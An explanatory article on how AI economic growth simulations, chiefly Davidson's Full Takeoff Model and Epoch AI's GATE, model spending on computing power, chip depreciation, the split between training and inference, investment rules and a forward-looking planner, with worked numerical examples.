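# How AI growth simulations model investment in computing power

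## How these simulations turn economic output into computing power

AI growth simulations are computer models of the world economy in which artificial intelligence gradually takes over work that people now do. Researchers use them to study how quickly that could happen and how much faster the economy might grow as a result. The models build on a pattern AI developers have observed for years, that AI systems can do more when more computation is used to build or run them. Researchers call this computation compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Because compute costs money, the size of the economy limits how capable AI can become in a given year. Once AI does useful work, it changes the size of the economy in turn.

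The two simulations that matter most here are the Full Takeoff Model, from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, from the research institute Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). AI spending grows at preset rates in the Full Takeoff Model, while an imagined planner chooses it in GATE, but the two models' accounting is nearly the same. Epoch AI asks users to read GATE's output as conditional forecasts, which are only as good as the assumptions behind them, and the same caution suits Davidson's model.

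### Dividing a year's output

Economists call the value of everything the world produces in a year gross world product (GWP). In GATE, every dollar of it goes to one of five uses. People consume it, or someone invests it in ordinary capital such as factories and roads, in AI hardware, in research on better hardware, or in research on better software. In symbols:

Y = C + J + I + Rₕ + Rₛ

GATE's budget constraint divides output (Y), measured in dollars, among consumption (C), ordinary investment (J), spending on AI hardware (I), and the research budgets for hardware (Rₕ) and software (Rₛ). Davidson's version divides workers, machines and compute instead of dollars, but in both, a resource put to one use is unavailable for the others.

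Epoch AI's starting values describe the world of about 2024. Combined with the 27% world saving rate that *GATE* cites, they give roughly this division:

| Use of output | Dollars per year | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption (C) | 80.3 trillion | 73% |
| Ordinary capital (J) | 29.4 trillion | 27% |
| AI hardware (I) | 200 billion | 0.18% |
| Hardware research (Rₕ) | 100 billion | 0.09% |
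| Software research (Rₛ) | 5 billion | 0.005% |
| Total (Y) | 110 trillion | 100% |

The world as a whole cannot borrow to build data centers the way a single company can, so an extra dollar spent on chips this year leaves a dollar less for another item in the table.

### A stock of chips that wears out

Spending is a flow, measured in dollars per year. The chips already in data centers are a stock, which past spending built up and which shrinks as chips fail or become outdated. The stock is easy to confuse with the year's purchases. Davidson's summary describes annual chip production, while the full model tracks both annual production and the stock. Epoch AI measures the stock in an awkward unit, FLOP per year, which is the computation the installed chips could perform if they ran for a year, much as engineers rate a power station in megawatts.

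The rule that carries the stock from one year to the next, its law of motion, is short:

Q(next year) = (1 − δ) × Q(this year) + H × I

Q is the stock of compute, δ is the fraction lost each year, and H is the hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that one dollar buys. Epoch AI starts its estimate of H from Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and costs $30,000 to $40,000, which gives roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar. It sets δ at 30%, based on how often graphics chips failed in an American supercomputer.

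In a one-year example, the stock starts at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, an estimate that *GATE* cites for all the AI hardware in the world. (Epoch AI itself starts from 10²⁸, reasoning that AI developers could not in practice obtain all those chips.) During the year, 30% of the stock, or 0.9 × 10²⁹, drops out, and the $200 billion of hardware spending adds 2 × 10²⁹. The stock ends the year at 4.1 × 10²⁹, a gain of 37%.

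Of that $200 billion, $90 billion only replaced what had worn out. If spending stayed at $200 billion and chips never improved, the stock would level off at about 6.7 × 10²⁹, where each year's purchases match that year's losses. Further growth would require more spending or better chips. The example omits GATE's surcharge for expanding quickly, which makes the last chips in a large order more expensive than the first.

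Other modelers use the same rule. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) calculates the stock of computing power, in FLOP per second, by adding each year's investment and subtracting depreciation. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) applies the equation to AI capital measured in dollars, with depreciation of 10% a year. The rate matters because 59% of a purchase remains after five years at 10% depreciation, but only 17% at 30%.

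### Why software reaches every chip and hardware only the new ones

Better algorithms let the same chips do more, and a count of raw FLOP misses this. Both Davidson and Epoch AI therefore work with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by an index of software efficiency:

E = S × Q

Epoch AI sets S to 1 at the start of the simulation. If a new training method then halves the computation needed for a given result, S rises to 2 and each chip counts as two.

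A lab can load a better algorithm onto a chip that it bought three years ago. It cannot load a better circuit design onto that chip. In the equations, S multiplies the whole stock, while H appears only next to I, the current year's spending. The yearly change in effective compute is then approximately

change in E = (growth rate of S) × E − δ × E + S × H × I

If the worked example continues into a second year with another $200 billion of spending, the stock would reach 4.87 × 10²⁹ with no technical progress. If hardware efficiency instead improves by 27.5%, Epoch AI's starting rate, the total would be 11% higher, because only the new chips benefit. An equal improvement in software would raise the total by the full 27.5%. The hardware gain spreads through the rest of the stock only as new chips replace old ones, and it would add nothing in a year when nobody bought chips.

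Software has also been improving faster than Epoch AI's starting rate of 70% a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, which puts Epoch AI's rate at or below the bottom of the range.

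Treating S as a multiplier on every chip is a problem, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks measured algorithmic progress into separate innovations and attributes 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is right, some of what the models count as software progress comes from buying more hardware, and a slump in chip spending would slow software progress as well as hardware growth. Epoch AI lists the use of a single index for software progress among GATE's limitations.

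### Training once, running every time

The owners of effective compute must then divide it between training and inference. Training builds an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Each model needs training only once, because anyone who holds the finished weights can copy them to any number of machines. Inference is the computation used each time the model does a task. GATE's second budget constraint, in FLOP instead of dollars, is that training and inference together cannot exceed E.

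In GATE, training determines which tasks AI can do. Epoch AI ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest and assumes that, past a threshold, every tenfold increase in training lets AI do the same number of additional tasks. If full automation were four orders of magnitude past the threshold, each tenfold increase would add a quarter of the tasks that remained at the threshold. Davidson's best guess for the distance from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them is also four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. Each year's training adds to the largest training run so far, and this total does not depreciate, although the chips do.

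Inference determines how much of each task gets done. Epoch AI converts it into "digital workers" by dividing the inference compute assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one human worker on it. That requirement runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP per year for the easiest tasks to 10²⁴ for the hardest, a figure loosely based on an estimate of the human brain's computation. With a 70% improvement in software, effective compute at the end of the first year in the example is about 7 × 10²⁹. Using half of this for inference would supply about 350,000 digital workers for the hardest tasks, if AI could do them at all, compared with a human labor force of 3.6 billion in the model.

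Up to a point, a model can make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power for inference, either to think longer or to try many answers and keep the best. With GATE's default settings, a task that calls for ten times more training compute than the model received requires a hundred times more inference compute. Epoch AI caps this inference multiplier at 100,000, so extra inference can replace at most a roughly 300-fold increase in training compute.

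The balance in practice is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates that the best split is about even. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that inference took 60% of Google's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and 65% at Meta in 2022. Those figures are old, but they are fairly close to an even split.

AI companies use compute for experiments as well as for training and inference. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats experiments as a separate third use, and Cunningham and colleagues note that labs often devote a large part of their compute to them. GATE does not include experiments in its split of compute, and Epoch AI derived the $5 billion software research budget from researchers' salaries alone, so the cost of experiments seems to be missing. The meaning of "compute" also varies between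 papers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it means only the inference that runs automated researchers.

### From automated work back to output

GATE adds digital workers to human ones on tasks that AI can do. But different tasks complement each other. For example, a construction firm with unlimited free design work still needs people to pour concrete.

In Davidson's toy calculation, AI automates half of all tasks and produces at least as much on them as people did. People then move to the other half, which doubles the number of workers per task, and output doubles. A very large number of AI workers would raise output further, but the tasks still done by people limit this extra gain to fourfold, under Davidson's best guess about the strength of that bottleneck. Automating half of the economy's tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight, while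 automating a fifth multiplies it by 1.2 to 2. The toy calculation ignores machines and buildings, which would also run short, but the full model includes them.

Higher output can pay for more chips, more chips allow more training and more digital workers, and these raise output again. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call this the economic feedback loop and distinguish it from a technological loop, in which automated research speeds up further research. The economic loop does not require AI scientists. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, find that automating production alone, so that machines make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate.

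Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the strength of such a loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. Elasticity is the economists' term for the percentage by which the second quantity in a link rises when the first rises by 1%. A low elasticity at any link therefore weakens the whole loop, and an elasticity of zero breaks it. Unlike the other links, the one from output to chip spending depends on someone's decision to spend the money rather than on an engineering fact.

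### Three decisions that look alike

Discussions of "allocation" in these models conflate three decisions. The first is how much of the world's output to invest in AI. The second is how to divide that money among chips, hardware research and software research. The third is how to divide the resulting compute between training and inference. GATE's solver makes all three together by setting five values for each simulated year: four of the five shares of output, which determine the fifth, and one share of compute.

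Reallocating existing compute can make the largest training run much larger without any new spending. GATE starts with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and with 10²⁸ FLOP per year available for running AI. Moving half of a year's compute for running AI into a single training run would make that run about a hundred times larger. Davidson likewise thought in 2023 that the largest run could grow a thousandfold or more just by using a bigger fraction of the world's chips. Such a jump happens only once, and afterward the largest run can grow only as fast as effective compute does.

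The division of spending between chips and research depends mostly on timing. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has doubled the FLOP per dollar about five times, while each doubling for software has doubled efficiency 1.25 times. Hardware research therefore looks like a good investment, but cumulative spending responds slowly to changes in the annual budget. Davidson calculates that if the annual hardware research budget suddenly began to grow at 17% a year instead of 5%, it would take about eight years for cumulative spending to grow faster than 10% a year.

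The simulations differ most in how they set total spending on computing power. In GATE's first year, AI hardware takes 0.18% of output, or $200 billion. Raising that share to 1% would lift spending to $1.1 trillion even without any economic growth. If the share stayed at 0.18% and the economy grew at its usual 3% a year, spending would take 58 years to reach $1.1 trillion.

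## Spending by rule of thumb

The simplest way to model spending on data centers is a spending rule, a formula that sets investment from current conditions such as this year's output or the number of tasks AI can already do. The modeler doesn't need to forecast what a data center will earn, because nobody in the model compares the cost of a chip with the income it will bring in.

### Solow's constant saving rate

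The oldest rule of this kind in modern growth theory comes from the economist Robert Solow. In his 1956 model, people save the same fraction of income every year, whatever return they could earn on it:

K(next year) = (1 − δ) × K(this year) + s × Y

K is the stock of ordinary capital, s is the saving rate, and δ and Y are depreciation and output as before.

In Solow's own setting, raising the saving rate has a limited effect because workers are scarce, so each additional machine adds less output than the last. Suppose that capital depreciates at 5% a year, the economy grows at 3%, and capital earns a third of all income. If the world raised its saving rate from 27% to 35%, output would eventually be about 14% higher than otherwise, but growth would settle back to 3%.

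Full automation changes this, because additional machines no longer need workers to run them. In Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note*, output is proportional to capital (Y = qK), and the economy grows at s × q − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is the depreciation rate. The saving rate, which the model takes as fixed, therefore has a permanent effect on growth. The note's example value for q is 0.5, meaning that a dollar of annual output requires two dollars of machines. With 5% depreciation, a saving rate of 27% gives growth of 8.5% a year, and 35% gives 12.5%.

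That result depends on which share the modeler holds fixed. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, investors put a fixed fraction of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it produces. The fraction doesn't affect the long-run growth rate, because the sector's own reinvestment soon far exceeds the money from outside. Doubling the fraction doubles the sector's capital at every date, so a sector that doubles in size every year reaches any given size about one year sooner.

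A constant share is a poor description of AI investment, which started from a tiny base and has grown much faster than the economy. Davidson therefore let the share grow.

### The Full Takeoff Model's investment rule

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on compute, hardware research and software research all follow the same kind of rule, and so does the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest training run. Each grows at one rate until AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and at a faster rate afterward:

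share(next year) = share(this year) × e^g, up to a ceiling

Davidson calls the switch between the two rates "waking up". He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he values the automation of 20% of tasks at roughly $10 trillion a year, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion. He thinks that impressive demonstrations could persuade investors before AI earns close to that much, but he does not model how that would happen.

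The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 22% multiplies spending by e^0.22, or about 1.25, each year. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* contains these values:

| Quantity | Level when Davidson wrote | Share of GWP | Growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips bought worldwide | $20 billion | 0.02% | 22% |
| Fraction of compute in the largest training run | Less than a thousandth of its ceiling | – | 75% |
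| Hardware research | $70 billion | 0.08% | 17% |
| Software research | $10–20 billion | 0.01–0.02% | 25% |

Before the wake-up, hardware research grows at about 4% and software research at about 20%, so the switch matters much more for hardware. The chip figure is now badly out of date, because GATE's starting value for AI hardware spending, for about 2024, is ten times higher.

Three quantities multiply to give spending on the largest training run:

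training spending = fraction of compute in the largest run × share of GWP spent on compute × GWP

Training spending is the product of economic output, compute's share of output and the fraction of compute spending that goes to the largest run, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson's 22% growth rate for compute spending is in dollars, so with the economy growing at 3%, compute's share of output grows at about 19%. Adding the 75% growth in the largest run's fraction gives 97% a year for training spending. If automation raises economic growth from 3% to 7%, training spending also grows four percentage points faster. Once investors have woken up to AI's potential, AI's success affects spending only through this faster economic growth.

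The ceiling on compute spending is 10% of GWP. Davidson reasons that wages make up about 60% of world output and that AI might someday play a similar role, then lowers the figure to allow for other costs. A single training run can use at most 10% of the world's compute, for example by using 30% of all chips for four months. Together, these limits cap spending on the largest run at 1% of GWP. The ceiling on hardware research spending is 3% of GWP in the full report and 1% in the summary. The higher ceiling seldom matters, because spending would take about 21 years to reach it from $70 billion. The ceiling on total compute spending also seldom matters, because AI can usually do every cognitive task before spending reaches it.

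### Ten years after the wake-up

Davidson guessed that the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $4 billion. The table below starts from that figure in the year investors wake up and applies his growth rates, with GWP at $110 trillion and growing at 3%. The middle columns differ only in how far the largest run's fraction of world compute can rise. The last column applies Solow's rule of investing a constant share of output.

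| Years after wake-up | Fraction can rise 10-fold | Fraction can rise 100-fold | Constant share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 1 | $11 billion | $11 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 2 | $28 billion | $28 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 3 | $73 billion | $73 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 4 | $96 billion | $194 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 6 | $150 billion | $1.3 trillion | $4.8 billion |
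| 8 | $232 billion | $1.4 trillion | $5.1 billion |
| 10 | $361 billion | $1.5 trillion | $5.4 billion |

In the 10-fold column, training spending rises 90-fold over the decade, but total spending on compute rises only ninefold. The other factor of ten comes from concentrating chips in a single run, which stops adding growth after about three years. In the 100-fold column, spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GWP after six years and then grows only as fast as the economy.

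Davidson expected the remaining room in 2030 to be between 10-fold and 100-fold, and the model's median is close to 10-fold. His report is inconsistent about how quickly the largest run would use up that room, giving 75% a year in some places and 110% in others. The faster rate doubles spending in the second year, to $56 billion, but makes no difference to the 10-fold column from the fourth year on.

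### Where the growth rates come from

Davidson describes his numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", which seems fair. For the growth of chip spending, he looked for industries that had expanded about as fast as they could. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, grew at 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and at 29% in the last two of those years. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45%. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, so if the number of factories doubled in that time, output would grow at 14% to 35%. Davidson turned each comparison into a rough range and averaged the three midpoints to get 22%. He would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%.

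None of the three is a close match. Wartime governments converted existing factories to make munitions, but nobody can convert a car plant to make advanced chips. TSMC could grow partly by hiring experts from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do. TSMC's workforce grew at only 8% a year, and Davidson doubts that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring.

There is even less evidence for the assumption that the largest run's fraction of compute grows 75% a year. Davidson estimates that the fraction of AI chips used in the largest run grew about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018, but he chose a lower rate because he expected it to become harder to make so many chips work together.

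Postwar American research budgets are the main basis for the 17% growth in hardware research. Defense research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, although from a small base. Research spending at the chip designer Nvidia grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. Davidson worries that steady 17% growth is too cautious, since companies might double their research budgets at once when they see what AI is worth. For software, he had estimates that research inputs grew 20% to 42% a year in three branches of machine learning. He started from 20%, because he had also used that figure to estimate how much progress research spending produces, and raised it to 25% to allow for stronger demand after the wake-up.

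### How takeoff speed responds to the rule

In Davidson's definition, takeoff begins once AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and ends once it can do every one. He puts the gap between these two levels of AI at four orders of magnitude.

He offers a simple version of the calculation that ignores AI's own contribution to research. In it, one of the four orders of magnitude comes from using a larger fraction of the world's chips. More spending, better chips and better software cover the other three at a combined 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is a continuous growth rate of about 92%. Spending contributes 22 points of this and software 31, leaving about 39 for better chips. Crossing the gap takes 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

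| Assumption about spending | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guesses | 7.5 years |
| Compute spending grows at 10% | 8.6 years |
| Compute spending grows at 40% | 6.3 years |
| Largest run's fraction of compute cannot rise | 10 years |
| Largest run's fraction of compute can rise 100-fold | 5.5 years |
| Training spending does not grow at all | 13 years |

Varying compute spending across the whole range that Davidson considers likely changes the result by little more than two years. The extent to which chips can be concentrated in one training run has about twice that effect.

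The case in which spending does not grow deserves more attention than it gets in the model. Davidson acknowledges that he does not model incentives to invest, and he calls his substitute assumptions "hacky". He has also allowed for a slower path, in which AI companies struggle to capture the value they create and cannot raise enough money for training runs that cost much more than $5 billion, even after many investors have woken up. In the ten-year table, by contrast, spending passes $5 billion within three months.

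The complete model adds delays missing from the simple version, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. It also lets AI speed up research and economic growth, which shortens takeoff to about five years. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and got a median of 2.9 years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, so the result also depends somewhat on the version of the model.

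Davidson ranked the seven inputs that affect takeoff speed most. The amount of training needed for full automation comes first, and neither the wake-up threshold nor any growth rate of spending is on the list. This is limited evidence that the spending assumptions matter less. The analysis in Epoch AI's code, *Full Takeoff Model*, moves one input at a time between a conservative and an aggressive value while the others stay at their best guesses. A reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that an input might matter more when the others take different values. For spending, the ranking also compares only slower growth with faster growth, so it cannot show what would happen if investors changed their minds after the wake-up.

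Oddly, a lower wake-up threshold can make takeoff longer. In the model's code, AI that can do 5% of tasks, close to the 6% threshold, needs about 27 times less training than AI that can do 20%. Investors who wake up at 5% therefore have about two years of rapid growth before takeoff officially begins, and they use up much of the room to concentrate chips. In the simple version, takeoff then lasts about nine years, compared with 7.5 years if investors wake up only at 20%, when all the room is left.

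A late wake-up still delays full automation, because the world takes longer to reach 20%. If training spending grew only as fast as the economy until the 20% point, while chips and software each improved at 25% a year, full automation would arrive about two and a half years later than with a wake-up at 5%. So a short takeoff in this model can be a sign that investors were slow to react.

### Compute growth as an outside forecast

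Some modelers go further and take the growth of spending or compute from an outside forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report forecasts that spending on the largest training run will climb to about $200 billion and then grow at 3% a year, while the computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. Davidson built on that report, but in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* he replaced such steady trends in hardware and software with progress that depends on research spending. The research spending itself still follows an outside forecast until AI begins to contribute.

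That change and others moved the median date for full automation from 2053 to 2043. Davidson attributes about six of those ten years to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and only about two to faster growth in training spending.

The timelines model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, also takes compute as an input. The group projects how much computing power a leading AI company will have each year, and the model calculates how quickly AI can then take over coding and research. In the model, faster research improves software but does not raise profits or pay for more chips. This may be a sensible simplification for a forecast of the next few years, since companies order chips and plan data centers well in advance. Over longer periods, it leaves out the economic feedback loop entirely. If AI made the world much richer, or a financial crash stopped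 construction, someone would have to revise the compute projection by hand.

### What a rule cannot react to

The best argument for a spending rule is that it starts from what people have spent. Davidson's readers can check his figure for TSMC and substitute a better one, and the investors in his model do not need to know what AI will be worth in 20 years. But using historical data does not show that a model could have predicted it. A reviewer complained that nobody had validated the Full Takeoff Model, and suggested running it from 2012 to see how well it predicted the next decade.

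Because this rule is so simple, investors in the model ignore things that would matter to real ones. If a laboratory proved in 2030 that full automation was five years away, spending would not change unless AI had crossed the 6% threshold. Doubling interest rates or heavily taxing data centers would also have no effect, unless the user guessed how investors would respond and changed the growth rates to match. Robert Lucas raised the general form of this objection in 1976, arguing that rules fitted to past behavior can fail once policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. GATE avoids the problem by having a planner calculate the returns, but it assumes that the planner can see the future.

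Davidson argues in defense that investors' calculations would hardly matter after a wake-up. He expects buyers to want far more chips than the industry can make, so production, rather than willingness to pay, would limit the growth of compute. His 22% is in effect a forecast of how fast factories can expand. If buyers would take every available chip whether the interest rate was 4% or 8%, leaving interest rates out of the model makes little difference to its results.

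This is a good answer for the first few years after a wake-up, but a weaker one over longer periods. A chip factory can take up to five years to build and pays off only if customers are still buying when it opens. Chipmakers' expectations, borrowing costs and taxes therefore affect how many factories they build and how many chips exist later. Davidson also ignores the higher prices that a shortage would bring. If the price of a chip doubled, buyers could spend twice as much and get no more compute.

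## Investors who look ahead and optimize

GATE uses what economists call a social planner, which finds the way of dividing the world's output over many decades that leaves households best off. Spending on chips is therefore a result of the simulation and has no wake-up threshold or preset growth rate. It changes when the user changes the price of chips, the difficulty of automation or people's patience.

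Epoch AI built this part of the model on the Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans framework, a standard tool of growth theory. In this framework, saving depends on what investment will earn, unlike in Solow's model.

### What the planner maximizes

The planner's goal, in *GATE*, is to make this sum as large as possible:

W = ∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

W is welfare, c is consumption per person, t is years from the start, and n is population growth, which Epoch AI sets at 0.25% a year. The formula converts each year's consumption into a measure of well-being, gives later years less weight, and adds up the results.

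The discount rate, β, is 5% by default. With an adjustment for population growth, well-being ten years from now counts 62% as much as well-being today, and well-being 30 years from now counts 24% as much.

The curvature parameter, η, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. An extra dollar is worth c^(−η), where c is consumption, so at the default of 1.45, a person whose consumption has doubled gets only 37% as much from another dollar. (The paper gives 1.45 in its table of parameters and 1.5 in the text.) Any value above 1 puts a ceiling on well-being. At 1.45, unlimited consumption in a given year is worth only 3.7 times as much as doubling that year's consumption, so even a planner who foresees enormous riches will not give up everything to reach them.

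Together, β and η determine the return the planner requires on an investment. If consumption per person grows at 2.75% a year, future dollars go to richer people, so the planner requires a return of 5% + 1.45 × 2.75%, or about 9%. Epoch AI supports its 5% figure with studies of the rates governments use to compare dollars in different years. Those rates are mostly 3% to 7%, and they usually already allow for rising incomes. GATE's planner is therefore less patient than the evidence suggests, so unusual patience cannot explain the model's enormous investments.

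### The last dollar in every use

Each year the planner must balance the five uses of output and the two uses of compute.

If the last dollar spent on chips did more good than the last dollar of consumption, the planner could improve the plan by moving a dollar from consumption to chips. Further moves would help less and less, because returns diminish, and eventually they would not help at all. At the best plan, the last dollar in each use is worth the same:

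c^(−η) = V(K) × ΔK = V(Q) × ΔQ = V(H) × ΔH = V(S) × ΔS

The left side is the value of a dollar of consumption. V(K) is the welfare that the planner gains from one more unit of ordinary capital, including its effects in later years, and ΔK is the amount of capital that one more dollar buys. The other terms are the equivalents for the stock of compute (Q), hardware efficiency (H) and software efficiency (S). Spending cannot be negative, so a use gets no money if its first dollar is worth less than a dollar of consumption.

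With GATE's starting values, this condition shifts spending away from ordinary capital. The simulation begins with $450 trillion of it. Output rises 0.35% when that stock rises 1%, and 6.5% of the stock wears out each year. One more dollar of capital therefore adds 8.6 cents to annual output, or 2.1 cents after depreciation. That 2.1% return is well below the 5% that the planner would require even if nobody were getting richer, so the planner has a reason to cut ordinary investment at the start, whatever AI is worth. Digital workers later make factories more productive and ordinary investment more attractive, but some of the early money for chips is available only because Epoch AI's starting values give other investments low returns.

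Chips must earn much more. After a year, 30% of a dollar's worth of chips has worn out, and at Epoch AI's starting rate of progress, the rest would cost 22% less to replace. That leaves 55 cents of value. With a required return of 9%, the chips must provide about 54 cents of benefits within the year to be worth buying now instead of a year later. (This leaves out GATE's surcharge for expanding quickly.)

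Those benefits can come from inference, which produces output immediately, or from training, which raises output in later years. The planner moves compute into training until the last FLOP there is worth as much as the last FLOP of inference. Buying chips can therefore be worthwhile even in a year when they produce almost no sellable output.

### Perfect foresight

The planner needs to know the future to work out these values. In the default version of GATE, the planner knows how much training each task requires, how quickly research will improve chips and software, and how output will respond. Economists call this assumption perfect foresight. Epoch AI describes the planner's knowledge of automation as "omniscient".

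A planner with perfect foresight can choose the whole path of spending at the start and never has a reason to revise it. Nothing unexpected happens, and the relative weights that the planner's discounting gives to any two future years don't change as those years get closer.

Under GATE's default settings, investing early takes a lot of confidence in distant results. Full automation requires 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP of effective training compute, and AI begins to take over new tasks about six orders of magnitude below that. Even with as much help from inference as Epoch AI allows, the largest training run must grow about 230-fold before AI can take over any new tasks and 200 million-fold before it can take over all of them. Davidson's investors speed up their spending only once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, but GATE's planner pays for the early stages of automation because the later ones are certain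 to follow.

Epoch AI is far from certain about the training requirement and lets users set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The planner then acts as if the chosen value were known. *GATE* includes an option that makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go, but it is off by default.

Perfect foresight does not always increase investment. A planner has less reason to invest early if they know that better chips are coming or that full automation needs 10⁴¹ FLOP.

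### How the computer finds a plan

The model is too complicated to solve with a formula, so Epoch AI's program searches for the best plan numerically. Each plan consists of five numbers for each of 160 years, or 800 in total.

The program starts with a guess for the 800 numbers and simulates the resulting economy. It then calculates welfare, works out how a small change in each number would affect it, and adjusts all the numbers to raise it. AI developers use the same method, called gradient descent, to train neural networks. The program repeats the process until further changes make little difference or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

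Some choices don't need a search. If workers can change tasks freely, for example, the planner should spread them evenly over the tasks that AI cannot do. The program calculates these allocations directly, which makes the search much smaller.

Users usually see only the first 80 years of the plan. If the calculation ended there too, the planner would have no reason to leave any factories or data centers for year 81. Epoch AI found that extending the calculation beyond 160 years made a negligible difference, which makes sense because well-being in year 160 counts only 0.05% as much as well-being today.

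Gradient descent can get stuck on a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than a very different one. The paper doesn't explain how the program avoids this during the search. Where the explanation belongs, the published text contains a leftover editorial note suggesting that someone add one.

Epoch AI checks the finished plan in two ways. First, the program solves a simpler version of the problem, in which the planner makes one set of choices for the years before automation, another for the period of partial automation, and so on. This restricted planner should never do better than the full one, so if it scores higher, the search for the full plan failed. The second check is needed because at very high consumption, well-being is so close to its ceiling that good and bad changes to the plan barely differ in score. The program replaces that part of the welfare formula with one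 that keeps rising, solves the problem again, and scores the new plan under the original formula. If the new plan scores higher than the original plan, the original search failed.

These checks can expose a bad plan but cannot prove that a plan is the best one. Epoch AI asks users to treat the results as conditional and warns in its documentation that they may contain optimization errors, especially for some ranges of settings. It advises anyone who gets a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot.

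### A quarter of world output in the first year

The default results are surprising enough to need checking. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of gross world product (GWP), and that the economy grows by 23% in 2027. Three months earlier, Epoch AI's *GATE* announcement put investment at 20% of GWP, or nearly $20 trillion a year.

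Growth rises sharply long before AI can do every task. In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

Epoch AI does not believe these numbers. The announcement called the first-year investment unrealistic, and Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance at around one in a thousand. They also tried the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030.

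An optimization error is probably not the main explanation. The planner still invests 15% of GWP when Potlogea and Ho switch on the model's options for uncertainty and for research benefits that investors don't capture. Actual investment in 2025 was far lower. They say they cannot identify the main reason for the gap, but they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That is a generous reading, given how far off the model was in its first year. The result is more useful for showing what the model's assumptions imply.

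### Why a planner might spend so much

Potlogea and Ho explain the result by arguing that reaching full automation sooner would be worth a great deal of money. Workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and fully automated AI could capture much of that value.

The original argument has no worked numbers, but an example shows how it goes. Suppose full automation would normally arrive in 20 years, and a surge of spending over the next ten years would bring it forward to the end of that decade. The world would then gain $50 trillion in each of years 11 to 20. Each year of spending has a matching year of benefits a decade later, so the surge is worthwhile if its annual cost is less than the present value of $50 trillion received in ten years, which is about $31 trillion at a 5% discount rate.

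The table shows how the answer depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Most worth spending per year for ten years |
|---|---|
| Ten years sooner, 5% required return | $31 trillion |
| Ten years sooner, 9% required return | $21 trillion |
| Ten years sooner, 15% required return | $12 trillion |
| Ten years sooner, GATE's welfare formula | $18 trillion |
| Two years sooner, 5% required return | $5 trillion |

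The GATE row assumes that the money comes out of consumption, which is otherwise constant at $80.3 trillion a year, and that people consume the whole gain. An extra dollar matters less to people when they consume more, so the planner values the $50 trillion gain at less than its dollar amount and the sacrifice at more. The planner would still give up 23% of consumption. Even if automation brought unlimited consumption in years 11 to 20, the planner would give up only 66%.

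The argument depends most on how much sooner the spending brings automation. If it speeds up automation by two years instead of ten, the worthwhile spending falls from $31 trillion a year to $5 trillion, which is still 25 times GATE's starting figure for AI hardware.

Labor compensation is also an imperfect measure of the benefit. If an AI company replaced every worker and produced the same output, it would collect $50 trillion and the world would be no richer. GATE's planner counts only additional output as a benefit. Under the model's production formula, adding one digital worker for every human worker, spread over all tasks, would raise output by 57%, or $63 trillion a year, with no additional factories. $50 trillion is therefore a reasonable figure for the value of a second workforce.

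But digital workers are expensive at first. One doing the hardest tasks would need $1 million worth of chips at GATE's starting prices if software didn't improve. So the argument also relies on chips and software becoming much cheaper before full automation arrives.

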